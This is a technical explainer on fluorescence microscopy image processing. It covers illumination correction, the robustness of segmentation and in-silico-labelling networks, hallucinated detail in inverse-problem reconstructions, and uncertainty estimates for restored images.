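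Suppose a nucleus has a true brightness of 1,000 and the offset is 100. At the centre, where the gain is 1.0, the nucleus reads 1,100. In a corner with a gain of 0.6, it reads 700. A program that marks every pixel above 800 finds the nucleus at the centre and misses it in the corner. Subtracting the offset and dividing by the gain gives (700 − 100)/0.6 = 1,000, and the same threshold then finds the nucleus in both places. With a threshold of 500, the program would find the uncorrected nucleus in both places but measure it as smaller in the corner, where more of its dim rim would fall below 500.

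Dividing an image by the gain without first subtracting the constant background creates a new error. If an empty patch reads 100 everywhere, division leaves it at 100 in the centre but raises it to 167 in the corner, where the gain is 0.6. *Phantom for fluorescence uniformity and distortion assessment* reports a related error in a near-infrared imaging system. After correction, a test cylinder containing no dye looked brighter at the edge of the field than at the centre, because the correction had amplified light that was not fluorescence.

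Subtraction alone is not enough either. The pipeline in *Image-based, pooled phenotyping reveals multidimensional, disease-specific variant effects* subtracts from each pixel the 5th percentile of that pixel's values across all fields in a well, which removes a background glow but does not correct the gain. In the example, subtracting the offset leaves the two nuclei at 1,000 and 600.

Even a perfect correction leaves the corner nucleus grainier than the central one, as with the faded lamp in the first section. It also cannot recover the sample's brightness at a pixel that has reached the camera's maximum value.

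### Finding the gain field

One way to find the gain field is to image something uniform. *FtsZ phosphorylation modulates tail-core binding to tune cell division in Bacillus subtilis* used a solution of fluorescein, a green dye. It averaged 100 fields with the light on to get $F$ and 100 with the light off to get $D$. To correct an image, it subtracted $D$ and multiplied each pixel by its value of $\text{mean}(F-D)/(F-D)$.

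Reference images used to correct uneven illumination often fail to match the experiment. Singh, Bray and colleagues (2014), in *Pipeline for illumination correction of images for high-throughput microscopy*, list outdated references left in the microscope's memory, a single reference applied to every colour, and dyes that behave differently in solution than in cells. They still found 10 to 30% variation across the field in a public set of drug-screen images that the microscope's software had already corrected with such references.

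They therefore estimated the gain from the experiment's own images. Their method averages all the images of one channel on a plate, smooths the average with a wide filter, and divides every image by the result. If cells land at random, each pixel gets about the same share of cells over many images, so the pattern left in the average is the illumination. On the drug-screen images, this second correction raised the accuracy of identifying each compound's mechanism of action from 84% to about 90%.

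The later methods CIDRE and BaSiC estimate the offset as well as the gain. CIDRE assumes that objects are equally likely to appear anywhere and that brightness has the same underlying distribution at every position. BaSiC (Peng et al.) first sorts the values of each pixel across all images from dimmest to brightest. It then represents each sorted image as the sum of a multiple of one smooth gain field, the offset, and a remainder that is zero at most pixels. Cells and bright specks of dust go into the remainder, so they have little influence on the gain. On synthetic images, BaSiC needed 10 images to match the accuracy CIDRE reached with 100. On real images, it reduced shading with as few as five images, and with about 100 it corrected shading as well on average as reference images did.

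All these methods fail if cells crowd one region. Suppose the illumination is even and cells of brightness 1,000 lie on an empty background of 0. Cells cover a central pixel in 80% of the images and a corner pixel in 40%. The averages are 800 and 400, so the averaging method assigns the corner half the gain of the centre. Dividing by this false gain makes corner cells twice as bright as identical cells in the centre. BaSiC makes the same kind of error in a film where one cell always sits in the middle.

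Peng and colleagues advise inspecting the estimated gain field for local blotches, which suggest that signal from cells has contaminated the estimate. However, if cells become gradually more crowded towards the centre, the estimated field would be smooth and inspection could miss the error. Singh and colleagues also check that cell density is uniform across the field of view, which would reveal this crowding.

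CIDRE and BaSiC are both still in use. *Establishment of an imaging-based screening pipeline* used CIDRE for its drug screen, and *Multiplexed embryo profiling links cellular state to zygotic genome activation* ran BaSiC on images of a dye mixture. Dye images contain no cells, so crowding cannot distort the illumination estimate.

The best method can also differ between channels of the same image. In *Automatic optimization of flat-field corrections by evaluation and enhancement (EVEN)*, Corbetta, Calvarese and colleagues (2026) corrected each channel with BaSiC, CIDRE and a third method that removes the repeating pattern left by stitching small images together. EVEN then scored the results and kept the best one for each channel. For one tissue image, it selected the third method for one channel and CIDRE for the other two.

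### What happens to neural segmentation

A segmentation network does not apply a fixed brightness threshold, so it can tolerate some shading. Rescaling the brightness of the whole image, a common first step, cancels a uniform change in exposure. But if shading makes a nucleus in the corner 60% as bright as one in the center, rescaling leaves that ratio unchanged.

Corbetta and colleagues tested the effect on Cellpose, a widely used segmentation network, with a stitched image of stained human cells. After correction, Cellpose outlined more cells, especially along the borders between tiles, where the raw image was dim. They caution that a higher count does not always mean better segmentation, because a network can also raise the count by splitting one cell in two.

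*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a different network, a UNet++, had only modest losses of accuracy from blur, noise and file compression, but larger ones from strong changes in brightness, contrast and stain colour. At the strongest contrast change, its Dice score was 0.88, but its Dice score for boundaries was 0.26. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. It is not very sensitive to errors at the edge. If a network draws a round nucleus with a radius of 18 pixels instead of 20, the Dice score is still 0.90, although the measured area is 19% too small.

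Newer networks built on SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, are more robust to some technical changes. In *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data*, three of them (Cellpose-SAM, μSAM and CellSAM) performed well when the signal-to-noise ratio varied. On the same fluorescence images, the older Cellpose model cyto3 often outlined only the nuclei, probably because the nuclear stain was so strong. It still detected the cells, so a cell count alone would not have revealed the mistake.

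Blur remains a problem even for the newer models. *Blind spatially varying PSF estimation for fluorescence microscopy* (2026) describes a test of CellSAM, Cellpose-SAM and three older Cellpose models on 68 artificially blurred images. The test measured average precision, the number of correctly matched cells divided by the sum of matched, missed and falsely detected cells. Sharpening the images with a restoration network before segmentation raised this score for all five models.

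### Adapting only the first layers

Networks for in silico labelling can fail much more severely. *Uncertainty-Guided Selective Adaptation Enables Cross-Platform Predictive Fluorescence Microscopy* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict stained nuclei from phase-contrast images, which show differences in a cell's thickness and density as differences in brightness. On ordinary brightfield images, the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the predicted and true fluorescence fell from about 0.98 to 0.16, and the network produced stripes and false nuclei in empty areas.

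An existing method called ADDA can adapt such a network without any stained images from the new microscope. It starts with a copy of the trained network $F_S$ and adjusts the copy, $F_T$, while training a second network $C$ to tell their outputs apart:

$$\min_{F_T}\max_{C}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log C(F_S(x_S))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-C(F_T(x_T))\big)\big].$$

Here $x_S$ is an image from the original microscope and $x_T$ one from the new microscope. Training alternates between improving $C$ and adjusting $F_T$ until $C$ can no longer separate the two sets of outputs. This brought the correlation for nuclei back to 0.91.

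Yang and colleagues' version of ADDA, SIT-ADDA, changes only the first few layers and freezes the rest, whereas standard ADDA may change any layer. Early layers respond mostly to contrast and texture, which a new microscope alters, while deeper layers respond to whole structures, which ought to stay the same. They tested it on CD29, a protein that is harder to predict than nuclei because its signal depends on fine texture. The correlation was 0.73 without adaptation, 0.77 with ADDA and 0.85 with SIT-ADDA. ADDA also produced false cross-shaped structures, which SIT-ADDA largely avoided.

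The team then altered the CD29 input images in three ways. The last column of the table gives SIT-ADDA's relative improvement in correlation over ADDA at the strongest setting.

| Simulated change | Settings | Improvement over ADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | brightness × 1.2, 1.5, 1.7 | 7.8% |
| Illumination gradient | 0 at the left, rising to 40, 80 or 120 at the right | 13.2% |
| Magnification | zoom × 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 14.3% |

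Adapting a single layer often worked best, although the strongest overexposure and gradient required adapting two. The 14.3% magnification result is less impressive than it looks, because the unadapted network already performed well under zoom and ADDA made it worse. Much of the 14.3% comes from avoiding that drop in performance.

The gradient test has a more serious weakness as a test of shading, because the team added the gradient to the image instead of multiplying by it. If a cell has an intensity of 150 and the background 50, adding 60 gives 210 and 110, which preserves the difference of 100. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 90 and 30, which reduces the difference to 60. The simulation therefore resembles stray light more than a dim corner, except in pixels that the addition pushes past the maximum value of 255.

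The scores are also a poor test of whether the predicted brightness is right. Correlation does not change if every pixel value doubles, and the team matched the brightness distributions of the predicted and true images before calculating the other two measures. Yang and colleagues describe the predictions as aids to segmentation and alignment, not as quantitative measurements of molecules.

A laboratory with no stained images from its new microscope cannot calculate a correlation to decide how many layers to adapt. SIT-ADDA trains five networks for each setting and chooses the setting with the lowest average ensemble disagreement. In the tests, lower disagreement went with higher correlation. Networks that make the same mistake can also have low disagreement, as in the first section, so low disagreement is better evidence for choosing between settings than for trusting a particular image.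 The team also selected training checkpoints by correlation on validation images. If those images came from the altered set, part of the procedure used stained images that a real user would not have.

In a more realistic test, the team trained the network on mouse kidney images from a laboratory microscope and adapted it to four other setups, including an iPhone attached to a teaching microscope and a 3D-printed microscope. Nine microscopists, blinded to the method, rated the adapted predictions higher than the unadapted ones. For the 3D-printed microscope in its basic configuration, adaptation improved the predicted nuclei but not the kidney tubules. Cellpose located nuclei with nearly 90% accuracy on all the adapted images. Without matching fluorescence images from the new microscopes, however, a clear nucleus in a prediction is only weak evidence that the sample contains a nucleus there.

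SIT-ADDA assumes that the new samples resemble the old ones, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If the new tissue really has fewer nuclei, training the network to make its outputs for the old and new samples indistinguishable could lead it to segment nuclei that aren't there. Centring a batch that contains only treated cells fails for the same reason.

### A failure that illumination correction did not fix

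The MitoCheck project filmed dividing human cells after silencing about 21,000 genes, and its experts labelled some of the nuclei by appearance. *Toward generalizable phenotype prediction from single-cell morphology representations* (Tomkinson, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained on 2,862 of these nuclei to recognise 15 categories, such as "apoptosis" (a form of cell death) and stages of division. On a random 15% of the nuclei held out from training, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.

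They then retrained the classifier 270 times, each time leaving out every nucleus from one image and predicting their labels. On average, the predictions were correct in only 22 to 26% of the held-out images. This is only loosely comparable with 0.84, which was calculated over nuclei rather than images, but the difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Many wrong predictions remained even when a probability of at least 0.9 was required.

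The random test was easier because nuclei from the same image appeared in both training and testing, so a classifier could benefit from anything those nuclei shared, such as focus or stain. *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks* (2019) had warned that improvements on randomly held-out data may not carry over to shifted data.

Tomkinson and colleagues extracted every feature with and without illumination correction, and the classifier did poorly on held-out images either way. The weighting of rare categories during training did not explain the poor performance either. Holding out a whole image may also remove many of the known examples of a rare category, which would hurt the classifier even if all the images had identical lighting.

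Dim corners in misclassified images are weak evidence that shading caused the errors, because correctly classified images from the same microscope probably have dim corners too. Repeating the held-out test after correcting the illumination is a better check because it changes only the suspected cause, but it depends on how well the correction works. For each labelled frame, Tomkinson and colleagues gave BaSiC only that frame and up to two on either side of it, from the same film. BaSiC is least reliable when it has very few images and they show many of the same nuclei in nearly the same places, as neighbouring frames do. In their test, this correction did not help, but some effect of shading may remain.

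Other evidence from the study still points to technical differences in brightness. Measurements of area and shape were more similar between MitoCheck and the newer JUMP Cell Painting images than measurements of intensity were. The datasets differ in stain, microscope and cell line, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether shading is the reason.

### Checks before the model runs

An estimated gain field can help detect imaging problems as well as correct uneven illumination. Singh and colleagues recommend checking the field for every plate. A sudden change in its pattern may mean part of the microscope has moved or failed, while an odd field on a single plate may come from one image full of bright debris. A laboratory can automate the comparison by dividing each plate's gain field by the previous plate's. If the gain in a corner falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the ratio there is 0.75 instead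 of 1.

EVEN can flag shading in stitched images with two measurements. One is the share of total brightness near the tile edges, which falls when the edges are dim. The other is the strength of the repeating pattern that the tile borders create. Corbetta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these measurements, using 40 good and 40 bad images. On a new set of tissue images, it recognised 84% of those judged good by eye but missed 38% of those judged bad.

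Other common checks cover focus and intensity. The researchers who used CIDRE in their drug screen discarded out-of-focus images before analysis. In *High-content microscopy and machine learning characterize a cell morphology signature*, a quality check on individual cells removed 9.2% of them after illumination correction. Counting pixels at the camera's maximum value detects overexposure. This check should come before any rescaling, which can hide the problem.

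Each check detects only the fault it measures. Averaging a gain field over a whole plate can hide a light leak in one well, although a feature inside a Cell Painting model can detect the leak, as a later section describes. A sharp, evenly lit image may contain a cell type absent from the model's training data, and a focus check may discard unusual cells along with bad images. The MitoCheck images had passed the project's automatic and manual quality checks. Tomkinson and colleagues had also removed one well from every plate because its centre was abnormally dark, yet their classifier still failed on most of the held-out images.

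## Why false detail can fit the measurement

A restored image should show the same light that the camera recorded, so a laboratory can check one against the other. If a sample that looked like the restored image would have produced a very different recording, the restoration is wrong. A good match is much weaker evidence that the restoration is right, because blur and noise can turn two different samples into the same recording. If the network restores the wrong one, its false detail fits the recording as well as the true detail would.

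Predicting the recording from the sample is the forward problem. Recovering the sample from the recording is the *inverse problem*. In symbols,

$$y = f(x) + e,$$

where $x$ is the sample, $y$ is the recording and $e$ is noise. The forward model $f$ now stands for everything the microscope does to the light, including the blur. Any method that estimates $x$ from $y$, whether or not it uses a network, is a *decoder*.

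### Two samples with one recording

Suppose a noiseless microscope blurs two pixels so strongly that it records only their sum. The sample has a bright structure in either the left pixel, (10, 0), or the right one, (0, 10). The recording is $y = 10$ either way. The difference between the samples is (10, −10), which the microscope records as zero. The patterns that a linear forward model maps to zero make up its *null space*, which here is every multiple of (1, −1). Adding one of these patterns to a sample changes the sample but not the recording.

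The null space also allows absurd candidates such as (500, −490), which we can reject because brightness is never negative. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of realistic samples, and suppose it contains only the two above. The *feasible set* of a recording is the part of $\mathcal{M}$ that could have produced it:

$$F_y = \{x \in \mathcal{M} : y = f(x)+e \text{ for some possible noise } e\}.$$

For $y = 10$, both samples belong to the set. They are $\sqrt{10^2+10^2} \approx 14.1$ apart, which is the largest distance between any two points in the set, called its *diameter*.

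Now suppose that 90% of the training samples are (10, 0). The table compares three answers a decoder could give, each of which sums to 10. Errors are distances from the true sample, and the averages use the 90:10 mix.

| Answer | Error if sample is (10, 0) | Error if sample is (0, 10) | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 1.4 | 12.7 | 2.5 | 18 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 14.1 | 1.4 | 20 |
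| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 50 |

A network trained on squared error learns to return (9, 1), the average of the two samples weighted by how often each occurs. *On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) proves that this kind of weighted average is the best answer under squared error in general. It also includes a two-sample case much like this one, in which always returning the more common sample gives the lowest average distance.

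The answer (9, 1) includes a small contribution from the rare state, but no real sample looks like it. A network trained to produce realistic images, for instance by penalising outputs that a second network can distinguish from real ones, has to avoid such mixtures and may return (10, 0) every time. The rare state is then missing from the results, even though every image looks convincing. Copies trained on the same data may all return (10, 0), so ensemble disagreement is zero. A re-degradation test doesn't detect the error either. The next section covers both checks on real fluorescence images.

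Average scores also hide the problem. If the rare state made up 1% of samples instead of 10%, always predicting (10, 0) would give an average error of only 0.14, but the error on every rare sample would still be 14.1.

Some generative networks return a different image on each run. One that had learned the right proportions would return (0, 10) in about one run out of ten, so a user who ran it twenty times would still have a 12% chance of never seeing that result. If the training set contained no (0, 10), training would not have taught the network to return it.

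### Separating the measured part from the supplied part

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, split an image into a part that the measurement determines and a part that has to come from the *prior*, the decoder's assumptions about what samples look like. For a linear forward model written as a matrix $H$, the two parts are

$$x_{\text{meas}} = H^{+}Hx, \qquad x_{\text{null}} = x - H^{+}Hx .$$

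The *pseudoinverse* $H^{+}$ turns a recording into the smallest image that fits it as closely as possible. In the example, it turns 10 into (5, 5). The left-hand sample is (5, 5) + (5, −5), and the right-hand one is (5, 5) + (−5, 5). The recording determines only the first term, so the second has to come from the prior.

Real blur rarely makes a pattern invisible. If it reduces the contrast of fine stripes to 1% of its original value, restoring them means multiplying the signal by 100, which also multiplies the noise by 100. Bhadra and colleagues therefore also put patterns that are too faint to recover stably into the null part. The cut-off depends on how much noise amplification the user will tolerate.

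They then define two *hallucination maps*. The measurement-space map subtracts the pseudoinverse solution from the measured part of the reconstruction. If a decoder returned (12, 0) for a recording of 10, its measured part would be (6, 6) and the map would show (1, 1), so the laboratory could find this error without knowing the sample. The null-space map subtracts the true null part from the reconstructed one. If the sample is (0, 10) and the decoder returns (10, 0), the measurement-space map is blank and the null-space map shows (5, −5) − (−5, 5) = (10, −10). The whole error is in the null-space map, which can't be computed without the true sample. This map is therefore useful for testing decoders on known samples but not for monitoring their output on new samples.

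The null-space map can also miss lost structure. Bhadra and colleagues set it to zero wherever the reconstruction has no null part, to avoid attributing error to a prior that the decoder didn't use. The answer (5, 5) therefore gets a blank map even though it has lost the structure entirely.

Their test used simulated MRI, which measures an image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and kept about a third of the frequencies. They trained a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, on 2,500 slices of adult brains and tested it on 69 adult slices and 69 from a study of children who had had epilepsy surgery. They compared it with two methods that use no training images. They measured structural similarity (1 is a perfect match) to the true image within the regions that the null-space maps marked as having structured errors.

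| Method | Adult brains (in-distribution) | Children's brains (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Total-variation penalty | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net lost its advantage on the children's brains, and in one example it produced false structures that the other two methods did not. The children's images also came from different scanners, so the drop could be due to anatomy, equipment or both.

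Bhadra and colleagues also used test data with phase errors that the forward model did not describe. These errors produced a false structure in the images from all three methods. The null-space map left the structure out because it is defined to show only false detail caused by the prior. An inaccurate forward model is therefore a second source of false detail.

### When a decoder transfers false detail

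The two-pixel case illustrates general results that Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. Write $\Psi(y)$ for the decoder's answer, which may be one image or several, and $d$ for the distance to the furthest of them. A decoder *transfers* a false detail $x_{\text{det}}$ onto a sample $x$, with size $\eta$, if $x + x_{\text{det}}$ is realistic and

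$$d\big(\Psi(y),\, x+x_{\text{det}}\big) \;\le\; \eta \;\le\; d\big(\Psi(y),\, x\big)$$

for a chosen group of recordings $y = f(x)+e$ of that sample, with $x + x_{\text{det}}$ itself among the answers for at least one of them. In the example, $x$ is (0, 10), the detail is (10, −10), and the decoder that always returns (10, 0) meets the definition for every $\eta$ up to 14.1.

Most of the results concern *consistent* decoders, whose answers would reproduce the recording to within the noise. If the noise is always smaller than $\epsilon$, a consistent decoder can only transfer details that satisfy

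$$\lVert f(x+x_{\text{det}})-f(x)\rVert \le 2\epsilon .$$

This is because a single recording has to lie within $\epsilon$ of both predicted recordings. With noise of up to 1, a recording of 10.5 could come from (10, 0) or from (0, 11). No recording could be consistent with both (10, 0) and (0, 13), because their sums differ by 3 and the noise allows a difference of at most 2.

The central theorem links false detail to accuracy. A consistent decoder with realistic answers transfers a detail $x_{\text{det}}$ of length at least $2\eta$ onto $x$ if and only if, given the same recordings, it is accurate to within $\eta$ for the sample $x + x_{\text{det}}$ and returns that sample without error at least once. The decoder that always answers (10, 0) is wrong on the rare sample because it is perfect on the common one. A laboratory can use this to look for the problem without knowing the true sample,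 but it needs a second realistic sample that would give the same recording.

Two bounds follow from the *worst-case kernel size* $K$, the largest diameter of any feasible set:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}K \;\le\; \text{worst error of any decoder}, \qquad \text{error of a consistent, realistic decoder} \;\le\; K .$$

The lower bound comes from the 2023 paper on optimal decoders. In the example, $K$ is 14.1, and the answer (5, 5) reaches the lower bound of 7.1 because its error is the same for both samples. The upper bound holds because a consistent, realistic answer lies in the same feasible set as the true sample, so the two cannot be further apart than the set's diameter. The upper bound also rules out transferred details with $\eta > K$.

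Iagaru and colleagues also prove that some false detail is unavoidable. If $\eta$ is less than half the diameter of $F_y$, a decoder with realistic answers will transfer a false detail of size $\eta$ onto some sample in $F_y$ under either of two conditions:

- It is very stable, meaning that for some answer $z$ in $\Psi(y)$, $d(\Psi(y+e), z) \le \eta$ for all possible noise $e$.
- It is consistent and its answers are concentrated, meaning that no two answers in $\Psi(y)$ are more than $\eta$ apart.

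Answers that all lie close together cannot be near both ends of a wide feasible set. The theorem would not apply to a decoder that returned both (10, 0) and (0, 10), but such a decoder would not choose between them. Iagaru and colleagues describe the unavoidable details as small, which can mislead because the size $\eta$ is a tolerance and the detail itself can be much larger. In the example, the theorem covers values of $\eta$ below 7.1, but the structure that moves from one pixel to the other has a length of 14.1.

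Stability can lead to false detail. Suppose the microscope is slightly more sensitive to the right pixel and records $x_1 + 1.01x_2$. The two samples now give 10 and 10.1. A decoder that tells them apart has to change its answer by 14.1 when the recording changes by 0.1, so a little noise can make it choose the wrong sample. A decoder that ignores changes of 0.1 gives both samples the same answer, so it must be wrong about at least one. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, identify the first problem, instability, as a common result of training, since training rewards a network for recovering both samples even if their recordings are almost identical. When they added random noise to the input of an MRI network 100 times and picked the worst result by eye, it contained a false dark area. Training with added noise makes a network more stable, but Iagaru and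 colleagues point out that it does not protect against false detail.

To remove the ambiguity, the laboratory has to shrink the feasible set, usually by measuring something else. In the example, one extra exposure that recorded only the left pixel would be enough.

### Estimating the diameter from example images

Nobody can list every realistic sample, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a library of example images. Their two algorithms amount to the following steps.

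1. Apply the forward model to every image in the library.
2. For each recording $y$, keep the images whose predicted recording differs from $y$ by less than the noise limit.
3. Measure the distances between the images that remain and take the largest as the estimated diameter.

In a small example, the library contains the images (10, 0), (0, 10), (6, 5) and (7, 7), the recording is 10 and the noise limit is 1.5. The predicted recordings are 10, 10, 11 and 14, so only the first three images are within the limit. The largest distance between them, 14.1, is the estimate of the diameter, and in the worst case every decoder has an error of at least half that, 7.1. If the library lacks (0, 10), the estimate drops to 6.4 and the unavoidable error appears to be only 3.2. The estimate cannot be too high if the library images are realistic. It approaches the true diameter as the library grows, but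 only if random sampling can reach every part of $\mathcal{M}$, and a rare cell state missing from the library makes restoration look safer than it is.

If no library image fits the recording, the method gives no answer. This is a serious problem for large images, which almost never match one another. In a collection of more than 16,500 MRI brain slices, even the closest pairs of measurements differed by more than noise could explain. Satellite images worked better because Iagaru and colleagues could cut 179 image pairs into over 160,000 small patches, each with many possible matches. Something similar might work in fluorescence microscopy, where blur is also mostly local, but they did not try it.

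A second method, used on the brain scans, tests one detail at a time. The user takes a detail from another image, keeps only its null-space part, and blends that into the reconstruction. If the result still looks realistic, the measurement cannot rule out the detail. In the two-pixel case, adding (−10, 10) to the answer (10, 0) gives (0, 10), which is realistic, so the user should not trust the answer. The detail (3, 3) has no null-space part, so the method adds nothing to the answer. On the brain scans, a cyst still looked real after this treatment, and a U-Net reconstructed the scan without it. A larger mass looked very different once only its null-space part remained, so the measurement did contain information about it. The method requires a linear forward model and someone who can judge whether the result looks realistic.

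Iagaru and colleagues also trained networks to sharpen blurred handwritten digits, leaving 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the missing digits. With noise, false digits appeared, such as a 9 in place of a 4, and they became more frequent as the noise increased. Leaving digits out of the training set was therefore not enough on its own to cause the errors. They report a kernel size of zero for the noise-free case, but this only means that no two digits in their finite collection had identical blurred versions. A larger collection might contain such a pair.

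On the satellite patches, the decoder's worst error was often close to half the estimated diameter, because it returned blurry compromises like (5, 5). On the MRI scans, the error was usually larger than half the estimated diameter, but of the same order of magnitude.

### Known microscopes and known samples

None of these experiments used microscope images, and the proofs assume a known forward model and a known limit on the noise, which microscopy often violates. Suppose shading dims the right pixel by 20%, so that the sample (0, 10) gives a recording of 8. A laboratory that still assumes a plain sum will look for samples that add up to 8 and may exclude the true one. A single noise limit is also hard to set because photon noise grows with brightness. A limit loose enough for bright pixels allows false detail in dim ones.

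The second assumption is that $\mathcal{M}$ contains every sample the laboratory will image, but an OOD sample can lie outside it. Suppose $\mathcal{M}$ contains only (10, 0), because nobody has yet seen the drug that moves the structure to the right. The feasible set for $y = 10$ then has one member, so its diameter is 0 and the upper bound implies a perfect restoration. But a drug-treated sample, (0, 10), would be restored as (10, 0), an error of 14.1. This wrong answer is consistent with the measurement, and it counts as realistic because it belongs to $\mathcal{M}$. The lower bound is safer, since adding new samples to $\mathcal{M}$ cannot shrink the feasible sets.

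In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling and colleagues tested a network that had been trained only to reconstruct images of ellipses from simulated X-ray projections. They gave it an image that also contained a bird and a logo. The network washed out the new detail and distorted the ellipse just above it, even though it had been trained on ellipses.

The theorems also require the decoder's outputs to lie in $\mathcal{M}$. Iagaru and colleagues note that checking this is closely related to OOD detection, for which they know of no general guarantees. A laboratory could avoid this check by letting $\mathcal{M}$ include every image without negative brightness. In the two-pixel case, this gives the correct diameter of 14.1 for $y = 10$, but any split of the 10 units between the pixels is then feasible, so the recording cannot be used to tell which pixel is bright.

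## Restored fluorescence images: checking for invented structure without ground truth

Biologists who restore a fluorescence image rarely have a clean image of the same sample, because the light needed to record one would bleach the dye or harm the cells. They therefore have to check for invented structure using the restoration network, images from earlier experiments, or the noisy recording.

### CARE and its ensembles

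Content-aware image restoration (CARE), released in 2018, did much to bring neural restoration into biology. It was tested on the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*, among other samples, which flinches under ordinary laser light even when anaesthetised. CARE's developers imaged dead, fixed worms at several laser powers and trained a U-Net to turn the dim images into the bright ones. They then used the network to restore recordings of live worms made with up to 60 times less light. Live worms would not keep still for a bright exposure, so the developers could measure the network's error only on fixed worms and had no direct check on the live images.

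Restoration also made later analysis more accurate. In beetle embryos, the average overlap between segmented and true nuclei rose from 0.47 with conventional denoising to 0.65 with CARE. In fruit fly embryos, sharpening the images along the depth axis cut the share of wrongly identified nuclei from 1.7% to 0.2%. The developers saw few hallucinations in their data, but they warned against using brightness in restored images to count molecules, because the network's output is not proportional to its input.

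They also gave users two measures of uncertainty. For the first, the network predicts a Laplace distribution for the true brightness $z$ of each pixel:

$$p(z)=\frac{1}{2\sigma}\,e^{-|z-\mu|/\sigma}.$$

The centre $\mu$ is the restored value, and the width $\sigma$ expresses the uncertainty. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, the same recording came from (10, 0) in 90% of training samples and from (0, 10) in the other 10%. The Laplace distribution that best fits the left pixel is centred on the median, 10, and its width is the average distance from the median, $0.1 \times 10 = 1$. Its 90% interval runs from 7.7 to 12.3. This interval is calibrated, since it contains the true value in exactly 90% of samples, but it always excludes the rare state's value of 0.

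The second measure is ensemble disagreement. The developers trained about five networks on the same data in different random orders and compared the distributions $p_m$ that the $M$ networks predicted for a pixel with their average $\bar p$:

$$D=\frac{1}{\log M}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

For a continuous distribution, an integral replaces the sum over $z$. $D$ is the epistemic term from the first section, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one network gives "dim" and "medium" a probability of 50% each, and another gives "medium" and "bright" 50% each. The two distributions overlap by half, and $D$ is 0.5. $D$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

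On noisy images of fly wings, $D$ was low where four networks predicted similar structures and high where their predictions differed. The developers suggested that $D$ might also reveal biological structures missing from the training set. But $D$ is 0 whenever all the networks make the same prediction, as they do for the rare sample in the two-pixel example.

Because $D$ is only the epistemic term, it leaves out any uncertainty that the networks share. Users therefore also need to look at $\sigma$, which is hard to interpret because CARE's $\sigma$ tends to grow with brightness, so a map of it partly reproduces the image. CARE's developers made short videos in which each pixel's brightness varies at random according to its distribution. Sampling each pixel separately shows where the network is unsure, but it cannot show that a structure lies in one of two neighboring pixels but not both.

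### Intervals with a guarantee

CARE's $\sigma$ is the network's own estimate and isn't guaranteed to match the real errors. *Conformal* methods correct such estimates using held-out images whose true content is known. *Learned, Uncertainty-driven Adaptive Acquisition for Photon-Efficient Scanning Microscopy* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2023) applied such a method to confocal, two-photon and multiphoton microscopes, which build up an image point by point.

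Their network produces a restored image plus a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. The bounds come from an asymmetric training loss. For a true value $x$ and a bound $\hat x$, the loss is

$$L_q=\begin{cases} q\,|x-\hat x| & \text{if } x\ge \hat x,\\ (1-q)\,|x-\hat x| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $q=0.95$, the loss is 19 times as large when the bound is too low as when it is too high by the same amount. Training therefore pushes the upper bound to a level that the true value exceeds about 5% of the time. The lower bound uses $q=0.05$.

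The calibration step then multiplies all the intervals by one factor, chosen so that the average share of true pixel values outside them, over $N$ calibration images, is at most

$$\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{N}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of misses the user will accept. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the 34 calibration samples that Ye and colleagues took from a public collection, the limit is 7.4%, which is stricter than 10% to allow for the small number of samples. The method then guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of the pixels in new images from the same source will lie inside their intervals.

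Interval coverage averaged over all pixels is a weak check on the structures a biologist cares about. If filaments occupy 8% of an image and the rest is empty background, intervals that contain the true value at every background pixel and at no filament pixel still have 92% coverage.

In practice, the intervals were wide at some hallucinations. In one two-photon image, the network produced a horizontal structure that the reference image lacked. The interval was wide there, and the structure disappeared when the network received more scans of the same sample. The same was true of a false dark region in a multiphoton image. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often an invented structure has a narrow interval.

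Bayesian networks estimate uncertainty by considering a range of plausible parameter settings instead of one. A common approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the restoration many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the results vary. Ye and colleagues object that this takes many passes and gives no strong guarantee without accurate assumptions about the data. Developers can still test the calibration. If only 80% of true values fall inside the stated 90% intervals, the intervals are too narrow, and developers can use held-out images to widen them until the average coverage is correct. CARE's developers ran this kind of test on their predicted distributions.

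### What a distribution shift does to the guarantee

The conformal guarantee requires the new images to be *exchangeable* with the calibration images. In practice, both must come from the same source under the same conditions. Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution and the calibrated intervals cover 90% of them. If a new dye doubles the typical error but the network predicts intervals of the same width, coverage falls to 68%, with no sign of the drop in the output. Calibrated Bayesian intervals have the same weakness.

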